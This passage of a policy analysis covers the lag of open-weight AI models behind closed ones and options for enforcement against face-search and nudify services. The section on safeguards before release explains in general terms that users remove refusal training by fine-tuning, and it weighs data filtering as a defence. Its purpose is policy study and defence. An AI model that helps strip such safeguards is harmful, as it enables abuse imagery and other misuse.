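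Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

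The gap grows until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 29 more days had passed by the time Raschka measured it:

64 + 29 = 93 days

Other estimates give a somewhat wider gap, particularly for cyber skills such as finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute gives its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The research group Epoch AI tracks general capability, and its *Open-weight models* also covers cyber skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the gap from the length of tasks models can complete.

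| Source | Date in 2026 | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General capability | 3 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to be catching up. But public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 tests, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Raschka notes that developers may also have stronger closed models that they have not released. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test, found an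 earlier Kimi model significantly weaker than the newest closed models.

If a dangerous capability first appears in a closed model, governments may have three to ten months before an open-weight model has it too. This delay hardly matters for face search and nudify services, because older models, such as the one PimEyes used in 2020, already do what the operators need.

### Agreements to collect fines abroad

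Of the proposals for improving enforcement, European regulators most favor having other countries help collect their fines. The Dutch authority has urged lawmakers to look for ways to enforce EU fines outside the Union and to consider criminal penalties, according to the newsroom Solomon. Ioannis Kouvakas, a lawyer at Privacy International, told Solomon that the GDPR "means nothing if it cannot be properly enforced".

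The same law covers Clearview and larger companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta, but experts told Solomon that the EU has been able to hold the larger companies accountable because they are established there. The difficulty of enforcing the law against operators abroad extends beyond face search. Two Greek officials described websites, apparently run from the United States, that published Greek citizens' phone numbers.

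The United States would have to agree to a treaty, which looks unlikely under the current administration. It would presumably want European courts to collect American penalties in return. Even with a treaty, an operator could move to a country that had not signed, as PimEyes left Poland, at least on paper. Moving would be harder for Clearview because its main customers are American police forces and federal agencies, so a treaty would work better on Clearview than on the anonymous services that are easier to copy.

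### Duties on hosts, payment companies and model repositories

A government can require the companies an operator depends on to stop serving it, instead of pursuing the operator itself. American attorneys general wrote to card and payment companies but could only ask them to do this, whereas British law already requires it of hosts that know they are storing a nudify tool. The closure of MrDeepFakes is the best evidence that losing a supplier can end a service permanently.

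The websites where developers publish models are also intermediaries. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends improving the model card, which describes a published model, and the model's acceptable use policy and licence. Many developers use permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute a model without conditions, so the developer has little legal basis for objecting to a harmful use.

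A stricter licence would not deter an operator who already ignores criminal law, but it could still help with intermediaries. A developer could tell a repository that a modified version breached the licence and ask for its removal, which would give the repository a clear reason to act without waiting for a court.

But operators can switch suppliers. A host that fears prosecution may also mistakenly remove a general image editor that has many innocent uses, and the editor's owner may have no quick way to appeal. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models are often modified in several stages in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for the result. Duties on intermediaries therefore seem most useful against the largest services, which need to keep a recognisable name and a working payment system.

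### Safeguards and limits before release

Developers of closed models can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These safeguards no longer work once a model's weights are released. As Casper and colleagues explain, a user who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter. If the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the user can train it a little further on new examples, known as fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. People have published thousands of text models altered in this way. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images.

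Casper and colleagues therefore want more research on safeguards that are harder to remove. One such safeguard is filtering the training data so that the model never learns dangerous material. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. It has worked less well against simple tendencies such as producing insults, and it was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes filtering as promising, but describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall.

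Another option is staged release, in which the developer first gives limited access to the model, looks for unexpected uses and publishes the weights only if the results are acceptable. This would work better if developers had agreed in advance what was unacceptable, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It proposes borrowing "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings from an existing framework for advanced AI.

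These methods do little against face search. A model that sorts a family's holiday photographs by person computes the same kind of face vector as one that identifies a stranger, so there is no separate dangerous skill to filter out. Filtering suits image generators better, because a model that has never seen a naked body would probably draw one badly, though operators could fine-tune it on pornography. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make safeguards harder to undo.

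A single developer that refuses to adopt safeguards can also supply everyone else. A government could go further and ban open weights, an idea that Washington debated and dropped in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, gives examples of benefits that a ban might take away. A broadcaster in New Zealand built speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf on a phone without a signal. Those benefits are a strong argument against a general ban, especially since a ban would not remove the image models already in circulation.

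### Liability for users and help for victims

Lawmakers can also punish people who misuse a model and help their victims. The Dutch authority's warning to users of Clearview is an example of the first approach, and Britain's new rules on fake intimate images do both.

Users are often easier to reach than operators. A schoolboy who uses a nudify site to make a fake nude image of a classmate can often be traced, while the site's owner may be anonymous. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also be held liable, even though there is no company to sue.

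But the authorities have to find the user first. Identifying police users was already hard, and private users leave even fewer traces. Punishment and removal both come after the harm, and removal cannot reach images that people have saved or shared privately. Where the users are children, a school may often be better placed to respond than a court.

Holding users liable works better for nudify services than for face search. The victim of a fake image may learn of it when someone shares it, and can then report it, but a woman whose stalker finds her through PimEyes may never learn how he did it. Requiring face search services to record searches and disclose them to the person searched for would make it easier to hold users liable, but only at services that obey the law.
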